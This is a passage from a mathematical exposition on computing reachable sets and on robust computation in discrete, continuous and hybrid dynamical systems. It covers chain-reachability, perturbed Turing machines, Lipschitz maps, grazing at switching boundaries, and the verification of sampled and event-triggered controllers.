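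For each large number a, let Fₐ be the same map with one more option. If x lies between a − 1 and a + 1, the next state may also be |x − a| − 1, which lies between −1 and 0. A system that moves up gradually from 0 eventually reaches this region and can then drop to any state between −1 and 0. The chain-reachable set of Fₐ is therefore [−1, ∞) for every a. With a = 1000 and errors just under 0.01, the system takes about 100,000 steps to reach the region around a.

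As a increases, the additional option moves to infinity. Any finite part of a name of F describes the map only on a bounded part of the line, and Fₐ is identical to F there if a is large enough. A machine can therefore never confirm that −1/2 is not chain-reachable for F, even though it is not. The proof by trapping sets fails because no bounded set contains [0, ∞). Collins adds that similar examples exist in the plane with an ordinary continuous map.

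This cannot happen if the state space is closed and bounded, because the chain-reachable set is closed and a closed subset of a compact set is compact. An engineer who knows firm limits for every speed, position and temperature in a system can therefore rely on the second part of the theorem.

### The best upper approximation

The theorem leaves open whether an algorithm could compute from above a set that always contains the reachable set but is sometimes smaller than the chain-reachable set. Collins proves in *Optimal Semicomputable Approximations to Reachable and Invariant Sets* (2007) that this is impossible whenever the chain-reachable set is compact.

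The proof determines exactly what follows from a finite amount of data. We divide the relevant part of the state space into finitely many cells I₁, …, Iₘ. Suppose we know an open set J₀ that contains X₀ and, for each cell Iᵢ, an open set Jᵢ that contains the image of the cell's closure. We first mark every cell whose closure meets J₀. Then, for every marked cell Iᵢ, we mark all the cells whose closures meet Jᵢ, and repeat this until no new cells appear. The procedure stops because there are only finitely many cells.

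Let V be the union of J₀ and the sets Jᵢ for all marked cells. If the search has stayed within the region that the cells cover, f maps the closure of V into V, so V is a trapping set and contains the chain-reachable set. Collins also constructs systems that fit all the data and together reach every point of V, so no algorithm can exclude any of these points without further data. As the data become more precise, V shrinks towards the chain-reachable set.

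With f₀, the search marks one cell after another until it has passed 1/3, however fine the grid. Suppose the search has marked a cell with closure [c, d], where d is between 0 and 1/3. The image of [c, d] contains f₀(d), which is at least d. The corresponding set J is open and contains f₀(d), so it also contains points to the right of d, and the search marks the next cell.

This limits what verification software can achieve. Collins lists HyTech, PHAVer, CheckMate and GAIO among the programs that approximate reachable sets. A program that computes upper bounds for general nonlinear systems can at best approximate the chain-reachable set. If an unsafe state is chain-reachable, a finer grid or a longer computation will not prove the system safe. The user has to change the system or supply exact information about it.

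Collins doubts that exact information helps much in such cases. If approximate data are insufficient, arbitrarily small changes in the data can change the answer, so an exact calculation may have no physical meaning. This argument is convincing if the parameter of the quartic map is a measured quantity such as a friction coefficient, which nobody can know to be exactly 0, but less convincing if it is a constant in a computer program, which can be exactly 0.

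The 2007 paper also considers which initial states are safe. Given an open set S of safe states, the invariance kernel of S is the set of states from which the system never leaves S. An algorithm may not be able to confirm that a state belongs to this kernel. Collins proves that the best lower approximation an algorithm can compute is the robust invariance kernel, which is the union of all compact sets C inside S that f maps into the interior of C.

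For f₀, let S be the open interval (−0.3, 0.1). Every state in (−0.3, 0] stays in S forever, and every positive state in S eventually leaves, so the invariance kernel is (−0.3, 0]. The robust kernel is empty, because if C is a non-empty compact subset of S with largest element b, then f₀(b) ≥ b, so f₀(b) is not in the interior of C. An algorithm that works from approximate data therefore cannot certify any initial state as safe, even though every state in (−0.3, 0] is safe.

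## Robust systems on a bounded space decide only decidable questions

Collins's theorem concerns the set of states that a system reaches from given initial states. A system can also work as a computer that answers a yes-or-no question about each input word. We encode the word in the initial state, as in the simulation of a Turing machine, and the answer is yes if the trajectory enters a particular region. A language is a set of words, and a system recognises the language L if its trajectory enters the region exactly when the input word is in L.

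Exact piecewise affine maps can recognise any semi-decidable language, including the set of all programs that halt. If their answers have to stay the same under arbitrarily small errors, such maps can recognise only decidable languages. Asarin and Bouajjani proved this for a few kinds of system, and Bournez and colleagues extended it to a much wider class.

### Turing machines with an unreliable tape

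Asarin and Bouajjani start with Turing machines, where the effect of noise is easiest to follow. When a tape is encoded as a number, a small error in the number affects only symbols far from the head. The n-perturbed version of a machine M therefore works like M, except that before each step the symbols more than n cells from the head may change arbitrarily.

The n-perturbed machine has many possible runs on the same word, and it accepts the word if at least one run ends in an accepting state. Let L(M) be the language that M accepts without noise, and let Lₙ(M) be the language of its n-perturbed version. As n grows, the noise moves further away and Lₙ(M) can only shrink. It always contains L(M), because the noise may leave the tape unchanged. The intersection of all the Lₙ(M) is L_ω(M), which consists of the words that the machine can accept however far away the noise is.

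For any fixed n, an algorithm can decide whether a word belongs to Lₙ(M). Symbols more than n cells from the head may change at any moment and so carry no information. The algorithm therefore only needs to track the control state and the 2n + 1 cells around the head. When the head moves right, a cell with an arbitrary symbol enters this window on the right and the leftmost cell leaves it. For n = 5, a machine with ten control states, two symbols and a blank has 10 · 3¹¹ = 1,771,470 such configurations. The algorithm lists them all and searches for a path to an accepting state.

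To confirm that a word is not in L_ω(M), we run this algorithm for n = 1, 2, 3, … until it finds an n for which the word is not in Lₙ(M). Non-membership in L_ω(M) is therefore semi-decidable. Membership in L(M) is also semi-decidable, because we can run M. Asarin and Bouajjani call M robust if the two languages are equal, so a robust machine accepts a decidable language.

Conversely, every machine that halts on all inputs is robust. If M rejects a word after visiting N cells, noise more than N cells from the head never reaches a cell that M reads, so the N-perturbed version also rejects it. Noise can change the answer only for words on which M runs forever and uses unlimited tape.

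For piecewise affine maps, they replace the window around the head with a grid of small cubes and search for paths from cube to cube. Their error estimate assumes that points in the same cube have nearby images, but a piecewise affine map may be discontinuous inside a cube. Blanc and Bournez also found the proof ambiguous about whether a transition between cubes represents one step or several, and gave a new proof for continuous maps.

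### How a map accepts a word

Bournez and colleagues consider computable Lipschitz maps f from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ to itself. A map f is Lipschitz if, for some constant K, the distance between f(x) and f(y) is at most K times the distance between x and y for all x and y. The distance between x and y is ‖x − y‖, where the norm ‖x‖ is the largest absolute value of the coordinates of x.

The initial state for a word w is (ν(w), 0, …, 0, 1), where ν(w) encodes w in base 4 using the digits 1 and 3. In three dimensions, the word 10 gives the initial state (0.8125, 0, 1). The accepting zone consists of all states with norm at most 1/4, and the computing zone consists of all states with norm at least 1/2. Every initial state is in the computing zone because its last coordinate is 1. The system recognises L if the trajectory of every word in L reaches the accepting zone and the trajectory of every other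 word stays in the computing zone forever.

The gap between the zones allows a machine to recognise acceptance from approximate data. The machine computes the trajectory step by step, with an error below 1/8 in each state, and halts when the approximate norm falls below 3/8. For a word in L, this happens by the time the trajectory reaches the accepting zone. For any other word, the true norm is always at least 1/2, so the approximate norm stays above 3/8 and the machine never halts. Membership in L is therefore semi-decidable.

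If there were no gap and every state with norm above 1/4 belonged to the computing zone, a system could recognise a language that is not even semi-decidable. To build one, we use the computable numbers xₚ from the argument that no algorithm can test for zero, where xₚ is 0 exactly if the program p never halts. The system's first step takes the code of p to a state with norm 1/4 + xₚ, where it stays. The system therefore accepts p exactly if p never halts. The map is computable, and it is Lipschitz if we make xₚ small enough for long programs.

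Bournez and colleagues introduced the gap to exclude this kind of undecidability, which comes from comparing real numbers and has little to do with the system's motion. Blanc and Bournez exclude it by asking whether the trajectory reaches a given ball and ruling out the case in which it touches the ball's edge without ever entering. They regard the 2010 paper's conditions on how trajectories end as very strong, and say these conditions make its analysis much simpler than their own.

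### The languages L, L_ε and L_ω

In the ε-perturbed system, the state after x may be any point of the cube within ε of f(x). Let L_ε be the set of words from which at least one trajectory of the ε-perturbed system reaches the accepting zone. Decreasing ε allows fewer trajectories, so L_ε shrinks. The language L_ω is the intersection of L_ε over all ε > 0. A word belongs to L_ω if and only if some state in the accepting zone is chain-reachable from the word's initial state.

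Every word in L is also in L_ω. Bournez and colleagues call the system robust if L = L_ω. In a robust system, for every word outside L, there is some ε > 0 such that errors of size up to ε can never take the state to the accepting zone. This ε may depend on the word.

Robustness is a property of the system, not of the language it accepts, as two maps on the square [−1, 1]² show. The first map leaves every state unchanged, so it accepts no word and L is empty. But with errors of up to ε per step, both coordinates can move towards 0. If ε = 0.001, the last coordinate can fall from 1 to 1/4 in 750 steps, and a smaller ε only increases the number of steps. L_ω therefore contains every word, and the system is not robust.

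The second map sends every state to (0, 1). It also accepts no word, but it removes the previous error at each step, so the last coordinate never falls below 1 − ε. For ε below 3/4, the perturbed system cannot reach the accepting zone, so L_ω is also empty and the system is robust.

### The proof by dividing the space into cells

Bournez and colleagues prove that non-membership in L_ω is semi-decidable for every computable Lipschitz map on [−1, 1]ᵈ. Since membership in L is also semi-decidable, a robust system can recognise only a decidable language. The proof approximates the map by a finite automaton, here a finite set of cells with links from each cell to its possible successors.

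For a whole number n, we cut the cube into (2n)ᵈ cells of side 1/n. For each cell V with centre m, we compute a rational point c within 1/n of f(m), then link V to every cell that contains a point within (K + 2)/n of c. The point c and the corners of the cells are rational, and we can replace K by a larger rational number if necessary, so a computer can determine exactly which cells to link. A cell is accepting if it overlaps the accepting zone.

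The links include every step of the system with errors of up to 1/n. Suppose that x lies in V and that y is within 1/n of f(x). Then

‖y − c‖ ≤ ‖y − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − f(m)‖ + ‖f(m) − c‖ ≤ 1/n + K/n + 1/n = (K + 2)/n.

The middle term is at most K/n because x and m lie in the same cell. So V has a link to every cell that contains y. Therefore, if a perturbed trajectory with errors of up to 1/n reaches the accepting zone, the links lead from the initial cell to an accepting cell.

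The links must not permit much more than this, or the automaton would tell us nothing about small errors. Suppose that V has a link to a cell W, and let x be any point of V and y any point of W. By the definition of the links, W contains a point z within (K + 2)/n of c. Since x is at most 1/(2n) from the centre of V, we get

‖y − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖y − z‖ + ‖z − c‖ + ‖c − f(m)‖ + ‖f(m) − f(x)‖ ≤ 1/n + (K + 2)/n + 1/n + K/(2n) = (3K/2 + 4)/n.

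A system with errors of up to (3K/2 + 4)/n can therefore follow any path of links, and it can end in the accepting zone if the last cell is accepting.

Bournez and colleagues state the smaller bound (K + 3)/n without deriving it. An error of this size is enough to get from the centre of a cell to the nearest point of a linked cell, but that point is usually not a centre, so the next step may need a larger error. Blanc and Bournez cover the space with balls of radius below δ and derive the bound (2K + 4)δ. The choice of bound does not affect the theorem, because all the bounds tend to 0 as the cells shrink.

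A word passes test n if the links lead from its initial cell to an accepting cell. Every word in L_ε with ε = 1/n passes test n, and every word that passes it belongs to L_ε with ε = (3K/2 + 4)/n. A word therefore belongs to L_ω if and only if it passes every test. To confirm that a word is not in L_ω, the algorithm runs tests 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halts when the word fails one. Each test takes finite time because it only searches a finite automaton.

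One transition shows how coarse the automaton is. Let f(x) = x/2 on [−1, 1], so that K = 1/2, and let n = 10. The cell [0.4, 0.5] has centre 0.45, whose image is 0.225. Taking this value as exact, we link the cell to every cell within (0.5 + 2)/10 = 0.25 of 0.225. These are the six cells between −0.1 and 0.5 that meet the interval [−0.025, 0.475]. The exact image of the cell, [0.2, 0.25], fits into one of them. The system would need an error of 0.35 to go from 0.5, whose exact image is 0.25, to −0.1, the far end of the linked cells. With n = 100, the cell [0.44, 0.45] is also linked to six cells, but they only extend from 0.19 to 0.25.

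The two maps on the square show how the tests distinguish a robust system from a non-robust one. For the map that sends everything to (0, 1), the links lead to cells whose last coordinate may be as low as 1 − 3/n. At n = 4 this is exactly 1/4, so the links still lead to an accepting cell. At n = 5 it is 0.4, and every word fails the test. For the map that leaves every state unchanged, each cell has links to its neighbours for every n, so the links lead from every initial cell to an accepting cell and the algorithm never halts.

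Because the space is bounded, the proof can divide it into finitely many cells. The Lipschitz constant K limits how far apart f can send two points of the same cell. The algorithm needs an upper bound on K, which we can build into the program because K is fixed for a given system. Each test needs only finitely many values of f, each to finite accuracy.

Bournez and Campagnolo describe an earlier argument of this kind by Fränzle, who called a system robust if it is either unsafe or still safe under errors of some size ε > 0. Fränzle proved that safety is decidable for robust systems on a bounded space, using the fact that such a space cannot contain infinitely many points at least ε apart. If the accepting zone replaces the unsafe states, Fränzle's robustness condition for a single initial state is the same as L and L_ω agreeing on a single word.

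### Noise alone does not make reachability decidable

The theorem's proof that L is decidable relies on the assumption that L = L_ω. For systems that are not robust, L_ω can be undecidable even when L is trivial. Asarin and Bouajjani proved that the complement of every semi-decidable language A is the L_ω of some system. If A is the set of programs that halt, then L_ω is the set of programs that never halt, which is not even semi-decidable.

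For Turing machines, the construction uses an extra symbol # that never occurs on the tape unless noise puts it there. Let M be a machine that accepts the words in A, and that on all other words runs forever and uses more and more tape. We change M so that it rejects where it used to accept, and accepts if it ever reads #. Without noise, the new machine accepts nothing. If a word is in A, the original computation uses only finitely many cells, so the head never reads a # written by noise far enough away. If a word is not in A, noise can write a # just beyond distance n, and the head will eventually read it. This works for every n, so L_ω consists of exactly the words outside A.

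For maps, a slow downward drift in a third coordinate has the same role as the symbol #. Asarin and Bouajjani take a piecewise affine map f in the plane that simulates M, and add a coordinate h, which starts at 2. While h is above 1, the new map applies f to the first two coordinates and leaves h unchanged, except in a small square around the state that represents the halting of M. The map is undefined there, so the trajectory ends without accepting. When h is 1 or less, the map sends the state to the origin, which now represents acceptance.

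Suppose first that M runs forever on a word w, and let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be the exact trajectory in the plane. In the ε-perturbed system, the state can follow this trajectory while h decreases by ε at each step, so after n steps the state is (xₙ, 2 − εn). After about 1/ε steps, h reaches 1 and the next step leads to the origin. Since M never halts, the trajectory continues long enough for this to happen however small ε is, so w belongs to L_ω.

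Suppose instead that M halts on w after T steps. Each step multiplies errors in the first two coordinates by at most a factor s, which depends on how strongly the affine formulas stretch distances. Let θ be the smallest distance between the states of the exact trajectory and the borders of the affine pieces. If ε is below θ/sᵀ, every perturbed trajectory goes through the same pieces as the exact one and enters the square where the map is undefined. The coordinate h has hardly moved by then, so w is not in L_ω. With s = 4 and T = 20, this bound on ε is about 9 × 10⁻¹³ θ.

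This result does not depend on the jumps that piecewise affine maps can have. Bournez and colleagues show this by constructing a continuous-time system that is computable and infinitely differentiable. They start from a smooth simulation of M in three dimensions and add a fourth coordinate h, which starts at 3. While h is between 2 and 4, the system follows the simulation, and if M halts, h rises and the system never accepts. If h falls below 2, it decreases to 1, and the system then moves toward the origin.

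Bournez and colleagues join these layers smoothly using the function that equals exp(−1/(x − a)² − 1/(b − x)²) between a and b and 0 everywhere else. It is infinitely differentiable, even at a and b. Its integral, divided by a constant, rises smoothly from 0 at a to 1 at b, so it can switch one rule of motion off and another on. As before, if M never halts, an error that lowers h at speed ε takes the state from h = 3 to h = 2 in time 1/ε. Bournez and colleagues analyse the errors in detail only for h. For the other three coordinates, they refer to the simulations by Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu. These simulations tolerate errors on an unbounded space and can be compressed into a bounded one by a function such as the arctangent.

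Without errors, these systems accept no word, so L is empty. They are robust only if L_ω is also empty, which means that M halts on every input. No algorithm can decide this for all machines, because for any program p we can build a machine that ignores its input and runs p, and this machine halts on every input exactly if p halts. So although the theorem guarantees that a robust system recognises a decidable language, no algorithm can decide from a system's description whether it is robust.

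### Every decidable language has a robust system

Conversely, *Computation with perturbed dynamical systems* (2013), by Bournez, Graça and Hainry, proves that every decidable language has a computable system that recognises it robustly. Other systems that recognise the same language need not be robust.

We can see why by adapting the argument for Turing machines that always halt. Let a continuous map simulate such a machine for the language, keeping the last coordinate at 1 during the computation. The map sends the state to the origin when the machine accepts, and sends the state and all nearby states to a fixed point in the computing zone when it rejects. If the machine rejects a word after T steps, a small enough ε keeps every perturbed trajectory close to the exact one for those T steps. After that, the state is near the fixed point and small errors cannot move it away. The word is therefore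 not in L_ε for this ε, and the system is robust.

Blanc and Bournez turn this idea into a criterion for continuous maps that send rational points to rational points. Such a map is robust exactly if, for every starting point and every target, the trajectory either reaches the target or enters a set that excludes the target and that the state cannot leave, even with errors of some fixed size. In a robust system, a trajectory that never reaches the target is therefore confined to such a set after finitely many steps.

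In this construction, errors must be smaller for longer computations, so an ε that is safe for one word may be too large for another. Suppose a single ε > 0 were small enough for all words, so that L = L_ε. Choose m large enough that K · 4⁻ᵐ is at most ε, and take two words with the same first m symbols. Their codes differ by at most 4⁻ᵐ, so the images of their initial states differ by at most ε. In the perturbed system, the first step from one word can lead to the exact image of the other, and the state can then follow the other word's trajectory without further errors. Since L = L_ε, L must contain both words if it contains either.

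The system's answer then depends only on the first m symbols. With K = 4 and ε = 0.001, we can take m = 6. Such a system could not tell whether a word contains an even number of ones, which is easy for a computer. A robust system can recognise such a language only because the permitted error may decrease from word to word.

If the permitted error may also decrease during a single computation, systems can recognize even undecidable languages. In *Computational Dynamical Systems*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) assign each configuration of a Turing machine a region of the state space with non-empty interior. The system must take every point of this region into the region of the next configuration, so a sufficiently small error in the encoded state does not change the computation. They prove that a smooth and smoothly invertible map of a closed disc can robustly simulate a universal Turing machine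 in this sense.

This is consistent with the theorem of Bournez and colleagues because the two definitions limit errors differently. Theirs allows errors of the same size at every step, however long the computation runs. A disc has room for only finitely many separate regions that each contain a disc of a given size, so a computation that goes through infinitely many configurations must enter smaller and smaller regions. An error of any fixed size can then eventually push the state out of its region.

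Cotler and Rezchikov prove that no structurally stable map and no area-preserving map can simulate a universal machine, even under the weaker definition. A structurally stable map is smooth and smoothly invertible, and its trajectories keep the same overall pattern when the map changes slightly. A universal machine can count upwards without end, so simulating it needs infinitely many separate regions, each of which the map takes into the next. On a bounded surface their areas would have to tend to 0, but an area-preserving map cannot take a region into a smaller one.

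## Continuous time and switching

Maps advance a system in steps, but cars, heaters and aircraft change continuously. Their behavior can be described by a differential equation x′ = f(x), where x′ is the rate at which the state x changes. Both theorems also hold for such an equation if f is Lipschitz, because a machine can then compute the state after any fixed time. If the system also switches abruptly from one equation to another, even the state after one second may be impossible to compute from approximate data.

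### The state at time t

If f is Lipschitz with constant K, the velocities of two solutions of x′ = f(x) differ by at most K times the distance between them. Solutions that start a distance d apart are therefore at most d·e^(Kt) apart at time t. Solutions of x′ = Kx attain this bound.

It follows that only one solution starts from each state. A machine can approximate it by Euler's method, which replaces the curve with straight steps of duration h and recomputes the velocity at the start of each step. If the speed never exceeds M, the velocity changes by at most KMh during a step, and one step causes an error of at most KMh²/2. Later motion can magnify these errors, but their sum at time t is at most (Mh/2)(e^(Kt) − 1).

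With K = M = 1 and a required accuracy of 0.01, this bound requires 86 steps to reach time 1 and about 11 million to reach time 10. The machine also has only an approximation of f, and an error of η in the velocity adds at most η(e^(Kt) − 1)/K. Both errors tend to 0 as h and η do. Given an upper bound on K, a machine can therefore compute the state at time t from names of f and of the initial state.

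Continuity of f alone does not guarantee a computable solution. *Relating the Computational and Logical Difficulty of Solving ODEs* (2026) cites a construction of a computable differential equation that has none.

### Several possible velocities

As with multivalued maps, a system may have a set F(x) of possible velocities at each state x. The solutions of the differential inclusion x′ ∈ F(x) are the paths whose velocity lies in F(x) at almost every moment. In *ε-Approximation of differential inclusions*, Puri, Borkar and Varaiya (1996) gave a method for approximating the states that such a system can reach at time t. Collins states their theorem as follows: if F is Lipschitz, then for any γ > 0 one can compute a finite union of polyhedra that contains all these states and whose points are each within γ of one of them.

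Collins and Lygeros (2005), in *Computability of finite-time reachable sets for hybrid systems*, restate the theorem in terms of names. They require each F(x) to be compact and convex, where a convex set is one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Their proof applies Euler's method to sets. One step of size h takes a set C of current states to the set of all states x + hv with x in C and v in F(x). If boxes describe C and F, a computer can carry out this step exactly.

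For example, suppose a system obeys x′ = −x + d, where the disturbance d may vary between −0.1 and 0.1, and starts at 0. At time 1, it can be anywhere within 0.0632 of 0. Euler's method gives a maximum distance of 0.0651 with ten steps and 0.0634 with a hundred. *Higher Order Methods for Differential Inclusions* (2012) develops methods whose error shrinks faster as the step size decreases.

### An equation that is not Lipschitz

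Collins shows what can go wrong without the Lipschitz condition using the equation

x′ = √|x| + ε,

started at 0. The square root is not Lipschitz near 0: between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, a hundred times the distance, and this ratio grows without limit closer to 0.

If ε = 0, the system may stay at 0 forever, or it may stay there until any time a and then follow x = (t − a)²/4, which satisfies the equation because its velocity (t − a)/2 equals √x. At time t, the system can therefore be anywhere in [0, t²/4], which is [0, 25] at time 10.

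If ε is slightly negative, the state moves down from 0 but never goes below −ε², so for ε = −0.01 it is between −0.0001 and 0 at time 10. If ε is slightly positive, the state moves up from 0, and for ε = 0.01 it is about 25.6 at time 10. As ε tends to 0, the state at time 10 tends to 0 for negative ε and to 25 for positive ε, so making ε smaller does not close the gap.

A machine that works from names therefore can't produce the lower list of the reachable set at time 10 when ε = 0. If it listed a small box around 25, it would list the same box for some slightly negative ε, for which the system stays near 0. The jump here occurs at a fixed time, whereas for the quartic map x + x² − 9x⁴, smaller changes in the parameter took more steps to show up.

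The upper list is still computable. *Semantics and Computability of the Evolution of Hybrid Systems* (Collins, 2011) gives separate conditions for the two lists, and the upper list does not need the Lipschitz condition. For an ordinary differential equation x′ = f(x), it is enough for f to be continuous and grow at most in proportion to the size of x.

In 2004, Collins called Lipschitz continuity "necessary" for lower-computability, but the example proves only that one cannot drop the condition altogether. For ε = 1, the right-hand side is still not Lipschitz at 0, but only one solution starts there, so the reachable set at time t is a single point. For a single point, one can compute the lower list from the upper one.

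### Advancing by one time unit

Bournez and colleagues transfer their theorem on robust systems to differential equations by using the map g that sends each state to the state one time unit later. By the bounds above, g is computable and Lipschitz with constant e^K, so the cell automaton for maps applies to it.

They state that the equation and its map have the same language L, the same L_ω, and the same L_ε for every ε > 0. The last claim is incorrect, because ε limits the error in the velocity at every moment in the equation, but the error in the position after each time unit in the map.

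Suppose that a perturbed solution and an exact one start at the same state. The distance between them grows at a rate of at most K times the distance plus ε, so after one time unit it is at most

ε(e^K − 1)/K.

This is about 1.7ε for K = 1 and 13.4ε for K = 4, so velocity errors of up to ε can move the state further in one time unit than a single error of ε in the map can.

In a system that pulls states together, the map is more sensitive to errors than the continuous system. An example is x₁′ = −x₁ and x₂′ = 1 − x₂ on the square [−1, 1]², with initial state (ν(w), 1). Without errors, x₂ stays at 1 and the system accepts no word. Velocity errors of up to ε = 0.5 never bring x₂ below 0.5, so L_ε is also empty. In the map, the distance of x₂ from 1 is divided by e at each step, and an error can then add up to 0.5. This distance can reach 0.5, 0.684 and 0.752 after one, two and three steps.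 The third step can therefore bring x₂ below 1/4, and x₁ is close to 0 by then, so for the map L_ε contains every word.

The theorem requires only that the limits L_ω be equal, and they remain equal after this correction. By the bound above, velocity errors of size ε cause errors in g of proportional size. Conversely, suppose that an error of size η moves the state from g(x) to y. Adding t(y − g(x)) to the exact solution from x gives a path that reaches y after one time unit, with a velocity error of at most (1 + K)η. If the path leaves the cube, we can shrink it slightly towards the centre, which adds another error proportional to η. Both systems therefore accept the same words in the limit as the permitted errors tend to 0, provided that the map records every visit to the accepting zone.

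To rule out missed visits, the proof assumes that accepted trajectories stay in the accepting zone once they arrive, although the definition of acceptance only requires them to reach it. The perturbed trajectories have to stay there too. Without this assumption, even L can differ between the continuous-time system and the map. For example, a trajectory that starts from (0, 1) and circles the point (0, 0.6) once per time unit passes halfway round through (0, 0.2), which is in the accepting zone. But it is back at (0, 1) at every whole time, so the map's trajectory never enters the zone.

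Collins's construction of the reachable set does not need this assumption. It takes the states that g reaches at integer times and adds all the states that the system visits during the following time unit. We can fix the automaton in the same way, by counting a cell as accepting if the system might get from it to the accepting zone within one time unit.

Collins uses this construction to extend the results on reachable and chain-reachable sets to Lipschitz differential inclusions. In continuous time, the chain-reachable set consists of the states that can be reached whenever we enlarge the sets of permitted velocities, however slightly.

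The two sets can differ, as they do for maps. For example, the solution of x′ = x² + ε that starts at −1 passes 0 only if ε is positive. The quartic map resembles this equation near 0. At any fixed time, a sufficiently small ε hardly changes the state, so the question is hard only when time is unlimited.

### Switching at a boundary

A hybrid system, such as a heater with a thermostat, follows a differential equation until its state reaches a boundary, where it switches to another equation or jumps to another state. Approximation can fail in a hybrid system within a fixed time and after a single switch, whereas for maps and Lipschitz equations it can fail only over unlimited time.

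Collins gives an example in which a trajectory grazes the boundary, touching it without crossing. The state (x, y) starts at (−1, 1) and moves with velocity (2y, −1), so that

x = −(1 − t)² and y = 1 − t.

The system switches to a second mode, where it stays, as soon as x reaches a threshold a. Without a switch, x reaches its maximum of 0 at time 1. If a is slightly positive, the system never switches, and at time 2 it is at (−1, −1). If a is slightly negative, it switches just before time 1 and is in the second mode at time 2. If a = 0, the trajectory touches the threshold at a single moment, and a machine cannot determine the correct outcome from approximations of a, however accurate.

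A trajectory that hits a corner causes the same difficulty. Suppose the state starts at (0, 0) and moves with velocity (1, 1), and the system enters mode 2 when x reaches a and mode 3 when y reaches b. It enters mode 2 if a < b and mode 3 if b < a. If a = b, an arbitrarily small error in either number can change the outcome.

Such borderline contacts have two interpretations. The upper interpretation, which Collins calls closure semantics, permits every continuation that arbitrarily small changes could produce. Under this interpretation, the set of possible outcomes at time 2 in the grazing example contains both (−1, −1) and an outcome in the second mode. The lower interpretation permits only continuations that remain possible under all sufficiently small changes. The example has none, so the trajectory ends at the threshold and the set of outcomes at time 2 is empty.

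Collins proves that the states at a given time are upper-computable under the upper interpretation and, with a condition on how trajectories cross the boundary, lower-computable under the lower one. The upper-computability result also needs a bound on the number of switches in a given time, since some models, such as the usual model of a bouncing ball, switch infinitely often in a finite time.

No interpretation makes the set of outcomes computable from both sides in general, if it agrees with the actual motion wherever that motion depends continuously on the data. Suppose some set of outcomes for a = 0 were computable from both sides. Its upper list would have to allow both outcomes, because each occurs for values of a arbitrarily close to 0. Its lower list could include neither, because each fails to occur for other values arbitrarily close to 0. The set would then contain both outcomes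 and neither, which is a contradiction.

Collins and Lygeros give an example in which the system has some freedom to choose when it jumps. A quantity y starts at s and follows s − 1 + (t − 1)² for two time units, so that without jumps it falls by 1 and rises again. Each jump adds 1 to y. The system may jump when y is at most 1, and it has to jump before y falls below 0. The number of jumps depends on s and on whether exact contact with the limits 0 and 1 counts as permitted:

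| Starting value s | Possible jumps if contact is permitted | Possible jumps if contact is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ only at s = 1 and s = 2, where a trajectory can graze a limit. At these values, permitting contact allows every number of jumps that is possible for nearby s on at least one side, while excluding contact allows only the numbers possible on both sides.

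### Crossing at an angle

If a trajectory meets a boundary at an angle, a small error changes the switching time only slightly. If the state approaches the boundary at a speed of at least c, moving the boundary by δ changes the switching time by at most about δ/c. Close to a grazing contact, the speed towards the boundary tends to 0 and this bound becomes useless. In the grazing example, a threshold of −0.0001 causes a switch at time 0.99, so a shift of 0.0001 from the grazing position moves the switch by 0.01, which is again the square root of the shift.

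*Bounded ε-reachability of linear hybrid automata with a deterministic and transversal discrete transition condition*, by Kim, Mitra and Kumar, proposes an algorithm for linear hybrid systems, assuming that trajectories cross switching boundaries without grazing them. The algorithm samples the motion at successive times and computes a set of states that all lie within ε of a reachable state.

A machine cannot confirm a clean crossing from the approximate position of the boundary alone. Suppose the state moves horizontally towards a sloping line. Any finite list of boxes around the line also fits a boundary with a tiny horizontal step, along which the state could slide before crossing. Collins therefore requires detectable crossings for the lower half of the result. This means that when a trajectory passes to the other side within a known short time, it must be able to continue there immediately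 from the point where it first meets the boundary. One can check this numerically by computing derivatives of the motion and of the function that defines the boundary.

Altın and Sanfelice (2021), in *Solutions and Reachable Sets of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, give conditions under which solutions depend continuously on the initial state and on perturbations from both sides. These conditions restrict, among other things, how solutions may touch the boundaries. Their result is compatible with Collins's, although they present it as a contrast, because Collins rules out a method that works for all hybrid systems and they identify systems without that obstruction.

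### Controllers with a clock and controllers with triggers

A neural control loop also switches, because the network changes the input to the plant from time to time. If it does so at fixed intervals, such as every 0.1 seconds, the switching times do not depend on the state, so no trajectory can graze a switching time and every trajectory goes through the same sequence of switches. According to Collins, this is essentially the only case in which one can compute a hybrid system's motion to any accuracy from every initial state.

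Suppose that the plant's velocity changes by at most K times a change in the state plus B times a change in the input, and that the network N is Lipschitz with constant Λ. During a sampling period of length h, the distance between two trajectories grows by at most the factor

e^(Kh) + BΛ(e^(Kh) − 1)/K.

With K = B = 1, Λ = 10 and h = 0.1, this is about 2.16. The map from one sampling time to the next is therefore Lipschitz, and it is computable if the plant's equation and the network are. The theorems on maps apply to it directly.

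The clock helps only if the rest of the loop is continuous. If the controller switches between full braking and no braking by comparing a number with a threshold, its output jumps as the state varies, even at fixed sampling times. Boundaries in the plant, such as the point where a wheel loses contact with the road, can also cause grazing.

An event-triggered controller computes a new input only when the state meets some condition. Altın and Sanfelice mention such controllers and vehicle platoon control among the applications of hybrid systems theory. Suppose a car is 11 metres behind another and closing the gap at 2 metres per second. Its current braking reduces the closing speed by 2 metres per second every second. The network takes a new reading only when the gap has shrunk by 1 metre, and its new command would then reduce the closing speed by 6 metres per second every second.

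The gap is 10 + (t − 1)² metres until a trigger occurs, so it touches the 10-metre threshold after one second. If the initial closing speed is slightly lower, no trigger occurs and the gap after two seconds is about 11 metres. If the speed is slightly higher, the car brakes harder and the gap is about 13 metres. A more accurate speed sensor cannot remove this difference when the true initial closing speed is exactly 2 metres per second.

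The difficulty depends on the set of initial states as well as the system. If the initial speed can range from 1.9 to 2.1 metres per second, the possible gaps after two seconds form two intervals, from 11 to 11.2 metres and from 13 to about 14 metres. The grazing trajectory adds nothing to their closure, because speeds just below and just above 2 produce gaps arbitrarily close to 11 and 13. The set is then computable from both sides. If the speed can only range from 1.9 to exactly 2, however, an arbitrarily small change in the threshold determines whether a gap of 13 metres is possible.

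A safety proof needs only the upper half, and Collins recommends the upper interpretation for proving that a controlled system works correctly despite disturbances. The software tool Ariadne implements the theory. At each borderline contact, the computation follows both continuations. In the car example, the gap stays above 9.9 metres in both cases for all initial speeds from 1.9 to 2.1, so a machine can confirm that the cars do not collide during these two seconds without deciding whether the trigger occurs.

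## What the two theorems assume and how often robustness holds

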